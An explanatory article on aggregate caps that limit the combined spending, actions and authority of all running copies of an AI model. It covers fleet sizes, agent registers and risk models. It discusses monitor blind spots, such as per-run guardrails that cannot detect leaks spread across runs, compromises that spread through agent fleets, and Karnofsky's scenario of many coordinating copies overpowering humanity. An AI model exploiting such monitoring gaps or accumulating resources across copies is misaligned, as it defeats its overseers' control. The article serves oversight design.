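# Caps on the total authority and resources of all running copies of an AI model

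## What an aggregate cap is and why limits on single agents do not supply one

An aggregate cap is a limit on what all the running copies of an AI model may together use or do, whether in computing power, money or actions that affect the outside world. The usual controls on AI systems apply to one copy or one action at a time. A model can run as thousands of copies at once, so every copy can comply with these controls while their combined resources and actions grow without limit.

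A *model* is a trained AI system, identified by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer has trained it, they can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own task and context (the text and files it is working from). An instance becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools that let it act outside the conversation, such as a browser, a payment account or a company's email. An agent's *authority* is what it is allowed to do, as set by the credentials it holds, the permissions attached to them and the approvals people have given it.

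A *per-agent limit*, such as a rule that an agent may spend no more than $100 a day, applies to one agent regardless of what the others do. An *aggregate cap* applies to the total across all the instances it covers, so one agent's spending reduces what remains for the rest.

### The arithmetic

If N agents are running and each may use at most c of some resource, together they can use up to N × c. Fixing c does not limit that total, because N can still rise. To keep the total within a budget B, an organisation must either keep N at or below B ÷ c or limit the total directly.

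If 10,000 instances each have a daily limit of $100 and 20 outbound messages, together they can spend $1 million and send 200,000 messages every day without any agent breaking a rule. A reviewer who checked the logs one agent at a time would find no violations.

N is also easy to underestimate. If each of the 10,000 instances finishes its task within the hour and a fresh one replaces it with a fresh allowance, 240,000 instances run in a day and the ceiling is $24 million. If agents may start other agents, the agents themselves determine N. When one agent starts ten, each of which starts ten more, and so on for four generations, the result is 11,111 agents with a combined allowance of about $1.1 million.

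An organisation willing to risk $500,000 a day could divide that budget equally among its 10,000 instances, giving each a daily limit of $50. This works only while the number of instances stays fixed, and it blocks an agent from making a legitimate $80 purchase even when thousands of others spend nothing. A limit on the sum avoids both problems, but it requires a running total across all the agents, which is harder to engineer than a check on each one.

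N × c is a ceiling, and on an ordinary day most agents will stay well under their limits. But an operator has less reason to treat the worst case as remote with copies of one model than with 10,000 separate employees, because the copies share weights and often instructions, and so may all do the same thing at once.

### How many copies run today, and how many could

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Under the limits in the example above, that many agents could spend $3 million and send 600,000 messages a day. The self-reported count covers only one platform, so the company's total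 internal use is at least that large, and it excludes all instances that customers run.

Anthropic uses a monitor to screen every action these agents take before it goes ahead, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards; Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human. Anthropic says the monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. This goes well beyond a spending limit per agent, but the reported figures include no ceiling on what the 30,000 agents may use together. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* quotes a post from the end of August in which the company said its internal use of agents had outgrown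 traditional approaches to access and monitoring.

Fleets also grow as individual users run more agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day with Codex, the company's coding agent. That is equivalent to each of them running more than two agents around the clock.

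The most detailed public estimate of how many copies a laboratory *could* run is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla 2025), written for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. It estimates that OpenAI's hardware could produce about 19 trillion tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) a day, then divides that total by the number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work. At about 240,000 tokens per workday, a figure based on the speed of human thought, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens, a range based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks of known length, it could run 2.4 to 24 million. The paper's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

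That interval is too wide to use for setting a cap. A "digital worker" here means as much output as a human produces in a working day, on tasks the model can already do, so a fast instance would count for more than a slow one. The hardware has also grown since the estimate, which assumed a total stock of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million by the end of 2025. With the other assumptions unchanged, the central figure would be closer to 11 million.

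In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gave a newer estimate for the whole world's supply. It estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents if they used efficient open models instead. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate the number of processors from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory because it is the bottleneck in making AI hardware. They warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the result. No single developer will have all of this capacity. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. If that share held and all of it went to running agents, the three would have between 7 and 51 million agents in total.

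Holden Karnofsky raised the worry about numbers in 2022, before any of these fleets existed, in a post on his blog Cold Takes titled *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need and assumes that training such a system takes far more of it than running one. Whoever trained the first system could therefore use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower people without being cleverer than them, if enough copies with ordinary human skills coordinated and had enough resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made the same observation about hardware in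 *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, a number that fits the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

Karnofsky was arguing about the defeat of humanity, and he assumed the copies would coordinate, which many readers will not accept. It is also doubtful that a hundred million copies would do the work of a hundred million people. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, suggests that the difficulty of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results could limit what even millions of automated researchers achieve. The case for an aggregate cap survives both objections because it doesn't depend on the copies coordinating or working productively. The 10,000 instances in the example can spend $1 million without a common plan, even if they waste all of it.

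### Permissions do not add up safely either

Amounts of money can simply be added up, but permissions can combine to allow something that nobody approved. For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer records and post summaries to a shared folder, while a second is allowed to read that folder and write to outside suppliers. Each permission looks sensible to the manager who granted it, but together they let customer data leave the company.

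*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of problem, though for the runs of a single agent and not for a fleet. It defines a *compositional authorization failure* as a run, or a set of runs, that violates a policy covering the whole even though every action passes its own check. The policy requires the agent to stay within the user's task (intent), base disclosures only on information its purpose allows (purpose), respect where its data came from (provenance), keep within what people agreed to share (consent), and use delegated authority only after a fresh check (delegation).

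Their running example is a scheduling assistant. Its user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. In one run a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes slot 10. In another run the calendar shows exactly the same free and busy slots, but the busy one is a confidential job interview, and the assistant proposes slot 11. Either proposal is fine taken alone. Side by side they show that the choice depended on the reason, which the assistant had no permission to reveal. In symbols, the purpose rule requires of any two runs t and t′ that

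if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here *low* stands for the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, *hi* for the sensitive context the agent can read, and *D* for the part of that context that the purpose allows it to rely on. *Obs* is what the agent discloses, and *α* keeps the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy. If two runs have the same *low* and *D*, their disclosures must match in those features.

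The main result is that a monitor cannot detect any violation of this rule if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Any run matches itself, so a single run always satisfies the rule. A monitor that never flags a compliant run can therefore never flag anything. Better software or a more capable judge model would not help. According to Pandey and colleagues, three ways remain to detect such violations: accept false alarms, audit afterwards with many sample runs, or compare runs as they happen. None of the six guardrail designs they surveyed compares runs.

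Nine language models also judged the scheduling runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked a step in three trials, about as often as it blocked harmless ones. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the violation in all 30 trials, and the other caught it in 17.

The paper does not extend its argument to spending totals, but they have the same structure. If the cap is $500,000 and each agent spends $100, 5,001 agents together exceed it, yet a monitor that checks each agent separately would find no violation. Addition is enough to detect this breach, but detecting the scheduling leak requires a comparison, so an aggregate cap would miss the leak even with perfect accounts.

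Where the harm does accumulate, a running total worked well in the one live test the paper reports. An agent built on Qwen3-30B, a model with openly published weights, handled a calendar task in which small disclosures, each within the rules, could together exceed what the user had agreed to share. Without a guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked each action against the agent's purpose, it went over in 20 of 60, no measurable improvement. With a guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit, it went over in none of the 60, and the guard blocked none of the harmless control runs. This was a small, synthetic test of one agent, and a second model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit even without a guard. The result supports keeping totals, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to keep one across thousands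 of agents.

### Budgets, registers and divided duties

Proposals for controlling the whole fleet fall into three groups. A shared budget counts every agent's use against one limit and blocks further use once that limit is reached. A register records which agents are running, on which model, for whom and with what authority, so that the number of running agents, N, is known. Rules that divide duties prevent any one model from carrying out every step of a sensitive process, however many copies of it are running.

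Individual companies already set budgets for their agents, mostly to control costs. When 32,000 employees at Cisco, the network equipment maker, began working with agents, its president Jeetu Patel feared overspending because the company did not know how many tokens they would need. Inc. Russia reports that each manager now has a token budget, an application tracks the use, and managers can switch off an agent that brings no return. These budgets limit total token use, which per-agent limits do not. But they cover only tokens, and an agent with the right credentials can do a great deal of damage with very few tokens.

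Registers are less developed. Anthropic can evidently count the agents on its own platform, and any company that runs a fleet needs some internal record of it. The public has a catalogue of products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the origins, capabilities and safety features of 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It does not track how many copies of each agent are running or for whom. It also found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society, which suggests that a register would be hard to build on voluntary disclosure.

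Organizations have long divided duties between people, so that the clerk who enters an invoice does not also approve the payment. Anthropic's screening partly applies this rule within one company, since an agent proposes an action and a separate monitor clears it. The separation is more useful if the monitor runs on a different model, because two copies of one model may share a blind spot.

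## Deciding what the cap counts and how high to set it

Before anyone can enforce an aggregate cap, they must decide whose use counts toward it, what it measures and how high to set it. A limit of 20,000, for example, can't be enforced until it is clear whether it covers one model or everything a developer runs, and whether it counts instances, dollars or messages. These decisions should depend on which harm the cap is meant to prevent.

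### Whose use to add together

The narrowest option is to cap a single set of weights. A developer can identify the weights exactly by computing a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. Every instance running that file then counts toward the cap, whichever product or customer it serves. Identifying the model by its commercial name is weaker, because the developer could sell the same weights under two names and get two allowances. But changing one number among billions produces a new hash and, on a literal reading of the rule, a new model with a fresh allowance. Light fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would be enough, even if the result behaves almost exactly as before.

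Counting a model's derivatives with it closes that gap. A *derivative* is a model made from another by copying, fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Someone then has to track which models derive from which. A developer can trace its own fine-tuned versions from its training records, but an outsider can collect outputs through the ordinary customer interface and train on them without telling anyone. The rule also doesn't cover a successor trained from scratch, so moving the fleet to one resets the count, and while both models run the developer has two full allowances.

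A cap on all of a developer's models covers successors and renamed products. The developer could get around it only by putting instances under another name, such as that of a subsidiary, partner or licensee, so the rule needs a legal definition of the copies a developer controls. But the cap counts an instance of a small model that sorts email the same as an instance of the flagship, which gives the developer a reason to use the whole allowance on its most capable model.

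The remaining option is to count by *principal*, the person or organization that an agent acts for and that pays for its use. If a bank runs agents on models from three developers and each model has its own cap of $500,000, the bank could lose $1.5 million without exceeding any cap. A single cap on all the bank's agents prevents this, provided the bank cannot open a second account under another name. However, a cap per principal does not limit a fault that affects many customers together. If 5,000 customers each run 20 agents, the most their caps allow, 100,000 agents can make the same mistake on the same morning while every customer complies.

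No single total covers both the losses a customer would bear and the damage from a fault shared across a model family. A sensible scheme therefore counts each action toward one total for the customer and another for the model family, and allows it only if both totals stay within their caps. The model family's total should carry over to its successor so that an upgrade does not create a second allowance.

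### Why copies of one model belong in one count

The argument for capping the total across all copies of a model is that the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes the factors and priorities that the company wants Claude to weigh in reaching its own judgments. Every instance starts with whatever judgment the training produces. If that judgment fails in a certain kind of situation, it is likely to fail in many of the instances that encounter it.

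Copies are not one agent, however. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows On Theory, points out that instances have separate contexts and share no memory, and predicts that this will continue for the foreseeable future. Many run only briefly, to do a subtask without information about how it fits into the larger job. This makes it harder for them to conspire, and two instances with different information may well decide differently. But a bad update or a malicious prompt that works on one copy can cause the same error in thousands of copies, even if they never communicate.

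Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put this into mathematics. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they write only for themselves and call the monograph preliminary. They model the harm from agent *k* as

L_k = a_k · J + ξ_k.

Here *J* is a shock common to all the agents, such as a faulty model update. It equals *M* with probability *p* and is otherwise zero. Agent *k*'s exposure to the shock is *a_k*, and *ξ_k* is the harm that agent causes independently of the others, with an average of *μ*. The measure of risk is *expected shortfall*, the average harm in the worst 1 − τ of cases, or the worst 5 percent when τ = 0.95.

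If the average exposure is 1 and *p* is no more than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches the following value as the fleet grows:

M · p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ.

With the illustrative values (*M* = 1, *p* = 0.03, *μ* = 0.15), the result is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The shock occurs in 3 percent of cases, all within the worst 5 percent, so three fifths of the bad cases include it. The average harm over all cases is only 0.18. Without a common shock, the bad-case figure would fall towards 0.15 as agents were added, because their separate errors would average out, but the shared error does not. The 0.75 is per agent, so doubling the fleet doubles the bad-case loss. An organisation therefore cannot make itself safer by adding agents and has to limit their number.

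Insurers face the same problem when many policyholders depend on one model. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* warns that a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says such failures can spread quickly and that the accumulation of losses is hard to model with existing methods, Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

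Some insurers are responding by narrowing their cover. The law firm Fenwick describes new AI exclusions and revised policy forms ahead of 2026 renewals. AIG has proposed exclusions too, but told regulators it had no plans to use them immediately.

Some in the insurance industry dispute that an AI model is a single point of failure. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports a presentation by specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, who argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modelers. They still expected it to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. The disagreement affects how high to set a cap more than what the cap should count, because even if simultaneous failure is rare, only a cap on the total across all copies of a model would limit it.

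Nagaraj and Lee also study compromises that spread from agent to agent. Suppose each agent is linked to *c* others on average, through shared tools or credentials, and a compromise crosses each link with probability *q*. If *c* × *q* is below 1, the outbreak stays small. If it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a fraction *S* of the whole fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−cqS).

At *c* × *q* = 2, that fraction is about 80 percent. Dividing the fleet into eight sealed segments reduces it to 10 percent, provided the outbreak starts in only one segment. If an attacker starts in all eight, the fraction returns to 80 percent. A cap on instances limits the number of agents an attacker could compromise, but it doesn't change *c* or *q*. Mixing models lowers *q*, because an exploit written for one model often fails on another.

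Another theorem is a reason not to rely on the model total alone. Nagaraj and Lee assume that every agent runs on a different model, with no shared prompts or tools, but that agents copy each other more under stress. If the weight each agent gives its peers rises from 0.10 in calm periods to 0.60 under stress, the bad-case harm is 0.292, compared with an average of 0.173. The agents become correlated by reacting to each other, and counting by model would not put them in the same total.

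No one has tested whether agents copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite herding experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human professionals. This suggests that models herd little by default, but they herded more when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying was profitable.

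To apply the theory, Nagaraj and Lee propose a fleet register that sorts agents into risk tiers by their autonomy, whether their actions can be reversed, and their *blast radius*, the harm their permissions would let them do. The register also records which model, prompts, tools and credentials each agent shares with others, because two agents with equal autonomy and permissions are safer together if they run on different models. When the organisation adds up its risk, it counts the common shock in full and averages only the independent errors. When a shared model is updated, the organisation has to validate the whole fleet again.

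The theorems are proofs about a simplified fleet, and the simulations check the algebra, so neither shows how often real fleets fail together. Nagaraj and Lee chose every number for illustration and say estimating the real values is largely an unsolved problem.

### Which quantity to limit

Once the organisation knows whose use it is adding up, it must choose a measure that tracks the harm.

| Quantity | What a limit on it restricts | What it can miss |
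|---|---|---|
| Concurrent instances | How many calls, logins or negotiations can go on at once | How fast each instance works, and how many run over a day |
| Computation | The work that the hardware does | Whether that work affects anything outside |
| Tokens | How much the agents read and write | Serious damage from a short command |
| Money | Direct spending | A contract that commits the company to pay later |
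| External actions | Payments, messages and changes to live systems | The difference between deleting a database and sending an email |
| Data leaving the system | The volume disclosed | How sensitive it is, since a password takes only a few bytes |

An *external action* here is one with effects outside the developer's or customer's test environment. Most organisations will need caps from more than one row of the table, because an agent that has reached one limit can often still do harm in another way.

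Each quantity can also be measured as a stock or a flow. A *stock* is an amount at a given moment or an accumulated total, such as the number of instances now running or all the money spent so far. A *flow* is an amount per unit of time, such as dollars a day. The two need separate limits. An organisation that caps spending at $500,000 a day allows $182.5 million a year. If it could not survive losing $20 million in a year, agents spending at the daily limit would pass that point on the 41st day without triggering an alarm. With only a yearly cap of $20 million, the agents could spend all of it in the first hour.

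Data leaks are the clearest case for a limit on the accumulated total. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, the copies could leak a 50-gigabyte customer database in 50 days, and resetting the cap each day would not undo any of the leak. The same applies to messages that together reveal a secret. For harms like these, the total should reset only if a person approves it.

A daily limit's effect depends on when the count resets. If a $500,000 limit resets at midnight, agents can spend $500,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500,000 two minutes later. A rolling window, which counts all spending in the past 24 hours, would stop the second payment.

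### Aguirre's limits on computation

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposes both a stock and a flow limit on computation in its chapter "How to not build AGI". Governments would set a hard limit of 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic, on the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model. They would also limit the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Both are starting values that governments could adjust. Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

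By his rough estimate, the reporting threshold for speed corresponds to about 1,000 H100 chips running a model. The cap is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 chips. A cluster running continuously at the capped speed would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

Aguirre wants to stop a runaway to superintelligence with limits that other countries can check. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be changed instantly. The chips it runs on are scarce and expensive, and only a handful of companies can make them. Computation is also much easier to count and audit than capability. He would back the legal limits with controls built into the chips.

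He concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The limits would also need regular revision. He cites a study which found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by about 30 percent a year, and that the computation needed for the same image recognition results fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the trend in image recognition held for the most capable systems, five years of progress would reduce the computation needed by a factor of almost 100. Governments would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵ FLOP to keep capability at the same level.

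The proposed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would only loosely restrict the number of copies. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) estimated, partly from leaked information about GPT-4, that a model needs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as humans do. At that rate, the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies. He applies the limit to a system of connected neural networks and other software, so a developer might argue that two unconnected fleets are two systems, each with its own allowance. Someone who wanted to cap all the copies of a model would have to specify that the fleets count together.

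### Why authority has no simple total

Three agents that may each spend $100 can together spend $300. But if all three may read the same payroll file, adding up their permissions would overstate what they can do together, because the second and third agents don't give the group access to anything new.

In other cases a sum would understate it, because permissions can combine, as with the two agents that together could leak customer data. In symbols, let *R(A)* be everything that someone can bring about with the set of permissions *A*. Then

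R(A ∪ B) ⊇ R(A) ∪ R(B),

and the left side is often larger. Checking for this takes far more than addition. A company with 100 distinct permissions has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples.

Different kinds of harm also cannot be converted into a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee list each kind separately and refuse to offset a privacy breach against a financial loss. For each reversible kind, they subtract the harm the organisation's controls can contain from the harm its agents could do. For each irreversible kind, they allow no subtraction and instead set a maximum probability.

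What an organisation can count is how many agents hold each dangerous permission. It might decide that no more than five may be able to delete production data, whether 100 agents are running or 100,000. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem on irreversible harm supports a limit of this kind. They assume that a common shock raises the chance that an exposed agent takes a catastrophic action from 1 percent to 50 percent. With *p* = 0.03 and τ = 0.95 as before, and a catastrophe worth 1 unit, the bad-case harm per agent is

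0.01 + g × 0.49 × 0.6,

where *g* is the fraction of the fleet that is exposed. If every agent is exposed, the result is 0.304. If half are, it is 0.157. Reviewing actions afterwards does not change it, because the damage has been done by then. That follows from an assumption about when review happens. A monitor that screens actions before they go ahead, like the one on Anthropic's internal platform, would reduce the figure to the extent that it caught the dangerous ones.

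A more ambitious approach is to give every action a score and add up the scores. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes this for military AI agents, whose individually minor actions might together commit a force to something it cannot reverse. Each use of a tool gets a score *ι(a)* between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is. An agent's consumption after *t* actions is

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_t).

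When an agent's total consumption reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. It must also present its planned actions and how much they would consume. A second budget limits the combined consumption of the whole swarm.

In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5.0 each, or 40 in total, but the swarm may use only 25. If five drones used their full budgets, the other three would have nothing left. This is an aggregate cap in the strict sense. However, the scenario is invented and hardly tests the budget. The share remaining never falls below 71 percent in the reported figures, and the restrictions on the drones come from other measures of control.

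Adding the scores has the same weakness as adding permissions. Two actions that each score 0.2 use up 0.4 of the budget, even if together they do something irreversible. The total is also only as accurate as the scores. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) instead measures each action by the loss expected to remain after recovery. With either method, someone must still set the size of the budget, and Sahoo leaves that to the commander.

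### Working back from a harm

Whoever sets the cap should start from the harm it is meant to prevent and work backward to a number. Bank supervisors use a similar procedure called *reverse stress testing*. They start from a bank's failure and look for the conditions that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test estimates how badly a given scenario would hurt the bank. Nagaraj and Lee consider reverse stress testing especially useful for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

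To set a cap this way, an organisation names a specific harm and estimates *T*, the smallest total that could cause it within a certain period. It subtracts *u*, the use that its count might miss, and divides the rest by a safety factor *m*:

B = (T − u) ÷ m.

Suppose a company could not pay its staff if its agents lost $6 million within 30 days. It thinks that agents on accounts outside the cap could lose up to $1 million, and it chooses a safety factor of 2. Subtracting $1 million from $6 million and dividing by 2 gives a cap of $2.5 million in any 30 days, or about $83,000 a day on average. *T* has to be the smallest total that could do the damage. If most attackers would need 50,000 instances but a skilled one could manage with 30,000, *T* is 30,000.

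The cap's time window has to be at least as long as the organisation takes to notice a problem and stop it. If the organisation finds false invoices only at the end of the month, a limit of $500,000 a day lets agents lose up to $15 million before then.

A developer can set a cap as a share of its capacity without working out how much the permitted copies could do or what harm could result. If its hardware produces 10 million tokens a second and each instance generates 50, it can run 200,000 instances at once, and a 10 percent cap allows 20,000. One instance running all day at that speed produces 4.32 million tokens. Epoch AI's estimates of the tokens equivalent to a human workday range from 240,000 to 8 million, so the 20,000 instances could do the work of between 10,800 and 360,000 people. Whether that is safe depends on the harm the cap is meant to prevent.

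A percentage cap also rises when the developer adds hardware, even if nobody decides to raise it. If the developer doubles its hardware, 10 percent goes from 20,000 instances to 40,000. Fixing the cap at 20,000 instances prevents this, but engineers could still double the fleet's output by doubling the speed of each instance. A fixed limit of 1 million tokens a second would hold the output steady, though the developer could then run 40,000 instances at half speed. A token limit therefore suits a harm that depends on the amount of work done, such as developing a weapon, while an instance limit suits one that depends on the number of copies, such as tying up every line at an emergency call centre.

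The formula would justify the cap of 20,000 if the named harm required at least 50,000 instances, 10,000 might go uncounted, and the safety factor were 2. If the harm required only 20,000 instances, the same margins would give a cap of 5,000.

A possible common shock lowers the cap further. Suppose a shared fault would cost $10,000 per agent and the organisation can bear a loss of $15 million. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values, scaled to that amount, a planner who assumed that agents fail independently would calculate an expected shortfall (the average loss across the bad cases) of $1,500 per agent and allow 10,000 agents. Including the common shock raises the expected shortfall to $7,500 per agent and lowers the cap to 2,000. Even that is too many if a loss above $15 million would be fatal, because some bad cases are worse than the average. When the shared fault occurs, the loss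 is about $11,500 per agent, so the organisation can allow only 1,304.

No organisation knows these inputs well. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fleet's history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none, so they recommend assuming stressful values and testing how much the answer depends on them. In the example above, if the chance of a common shock were 1 percent, the expected-shortfall method would allow 4,285 agents. At 5 percent it would allow 1,304, because the worst 5 percent of cases would then consist entirely of the shock. An organisation that cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth should start from the lower cap.

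## Keeping a register of every running agent

An organisation has to know which agent took an action, and for whom, to charge it to the right total. Suppose 400 agents share one company credit card and one login to a supplier's website. The card statement shows that they spent $30,000, but not which department's agents spent it, which models they ran on or how to stop the ones responsible. With a register of running agents, the organisation can enter each payment in a *ledger*, the running account to which it charges every agent's use.

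Some caps work without a register. A developer that limits its fleet to 1 million tokens a second can read the total from its own servers without knowing who is using them. But a cap per customer requires knowing which agents belong to which customer, and a limit on how many agents may delete production data requires a list of the agents with that permission. The operator also has to know which agents to switch off when the total gets too high.

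A useful record has at least six fields.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The hash of the weights and the model family | Nobody can tell which agents a faulty update affects |
| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acts for | The ledger has no account to charge |
| Authority | The agent's credentials, permissions and approvals | Nobody can count the agents that hold a dangerous permission |
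| Parent | The agent or person that started it | An agent can get a fresh allowance by starting another |
| Start and expiry | When it began and when its credentials lapse | Finished agents stay in the count |
| Way to stop it | The switch or credential that ends it, and who may use it | The operator can see an agent overspending but cannot halt it |

Each record has to describe one running agent. An entry for a product called "invoice assistant" could stand for one instance or for 5,000.

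### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as basic ways to track who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them.

An *agent identifier* shows that an output came from an agent, and possibly from which one. In a request to a website, the identifier could be a header, which is a short piece of data sent with the request. The identifier can also carry an *agent card*, which describes the underlying model, the instance, and the people and companies behind it. The description of the instance might include its tools, permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent started it. A regulator who received reports of a scam could match the identifier on the scam's payments to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

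*Real-time monitoring* means that software checks what agents are doing as they do it and can pause or block them. It works best for clear rules, such as the usage caps for particular users or agents that Chan and colleagues give as an example. A monitor could also combine information from many agents to catch risks such as a vast number of them moving money quickly, which could crash a market even though one agent doing so may be harmless. If the monitor flags an agent that runs many others or uses a lot of computing power, the company could pause it until the user confirms, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud.

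*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. They have to be kept after the agent finishes, because harm may appear later. If a user starts another agent with the same inputs and memory, investigators may have to combine the two logs. A cap also needs to link an agent to its replacement, and counting both under the same principal does this.

Keeping a register is easiest when a company runs the agents for its users, because it can already see everything that goes in and out. If users download a model and run it themselves, only they can see all of this, and they can omit the agent's identifier or make one up. A cloud provider can notice a deployment that uses a lot of computing power, but a website's operator sees only the requests that reach the site. The logs are scattered among the services that the agent used, and the users may keep none of their own.

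Chan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Cloud providers could ask large customers to prove that they use identifiers or monitoring, and websites and tool providers could refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. Independent bodies might have to certify the identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites. A small deployment on private hardware that browses the web like a person could still escape both. Chan and colleagues call for more research into the methods and their harms rather than immediate adoption.

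### What engineers and companies have produced since

Several engineers have since written Internet-Drafts on agent identity. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and they lapse after six months unless renewed. Of these drafts, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) comes closest to a public register. The sixth and latest version is dated 27 October 2026 and expires on 30 April 2027. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing in the IETF. Drake intended the April version for the standards track, but the latest version's intended status is "Experimental".

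In this scheme, competing registrars would enrol agents, and a single registry operator would keep the master record. Each identity would get a permanent identifier. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity would also need its own physical security chip or token, certified by the manufacturer and never used for another identity. An agent could enrol with an ordinary software key at a lower level, which does not guarantee that identities are scarce.

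The scheme would be of little use for a cap. The record contains the identifier, the enrolment date, the current registrar and the history of chips and keys. Drake excludes the operator's contact details and the agent's capabilities and roles because he wants other services to decide on behaviour and permissions. Nobody may revoke an identity, so the register offers no way to stop an agent. Of the six fields in the table, it supplies at most a start date, and that is the date of enrolment, not of the current run. A server's chip also normally supports only one identity, so 500 instances on one server would have to share it, use weaker software keys or each have a physical token.

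*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by engineers from OpenAI, the login company Okta and Amazon's cloud business AWS, takes a more modest approach and explains how to apply existing standards for logins and permissions to agents. This would help an organisation issue the credentials that a register lists, but the organisation would still have to build the register.

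Cloud companies already sell registers to their customers. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August. According to AWS's documentation for the preview version, someone publishes a record of an agent or tool, a curator approves the record, and colleagues can then search for the agent or tool and reuse it. The registry is therefore a catalogue of what can be run, and the documentation doesn't describe any count of running copies.

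Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, its system for managing agents, to commercial customers on 1 May. Microsoft describes the system's register as a comprehensive inventory of all the agents in an organisation, and states in its documentation that the system covers agents wherever the customer built or acquired them. These are the seller's own descriptions, and the completeness of such an inventory depends on how agents are added to it.

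### Declaring, detecting and refusing

The simplest way to fill a register is to ask people to declare their agents. AWS's publishing process works this way, as does the "Signature Agent Card" described in a draft posted to the IETF. The card is a file in which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and cryptographic keys. Declaration takes little effort and is often the only way to learn what an agent is for, but it misses agents that people forget or choose not to declare.

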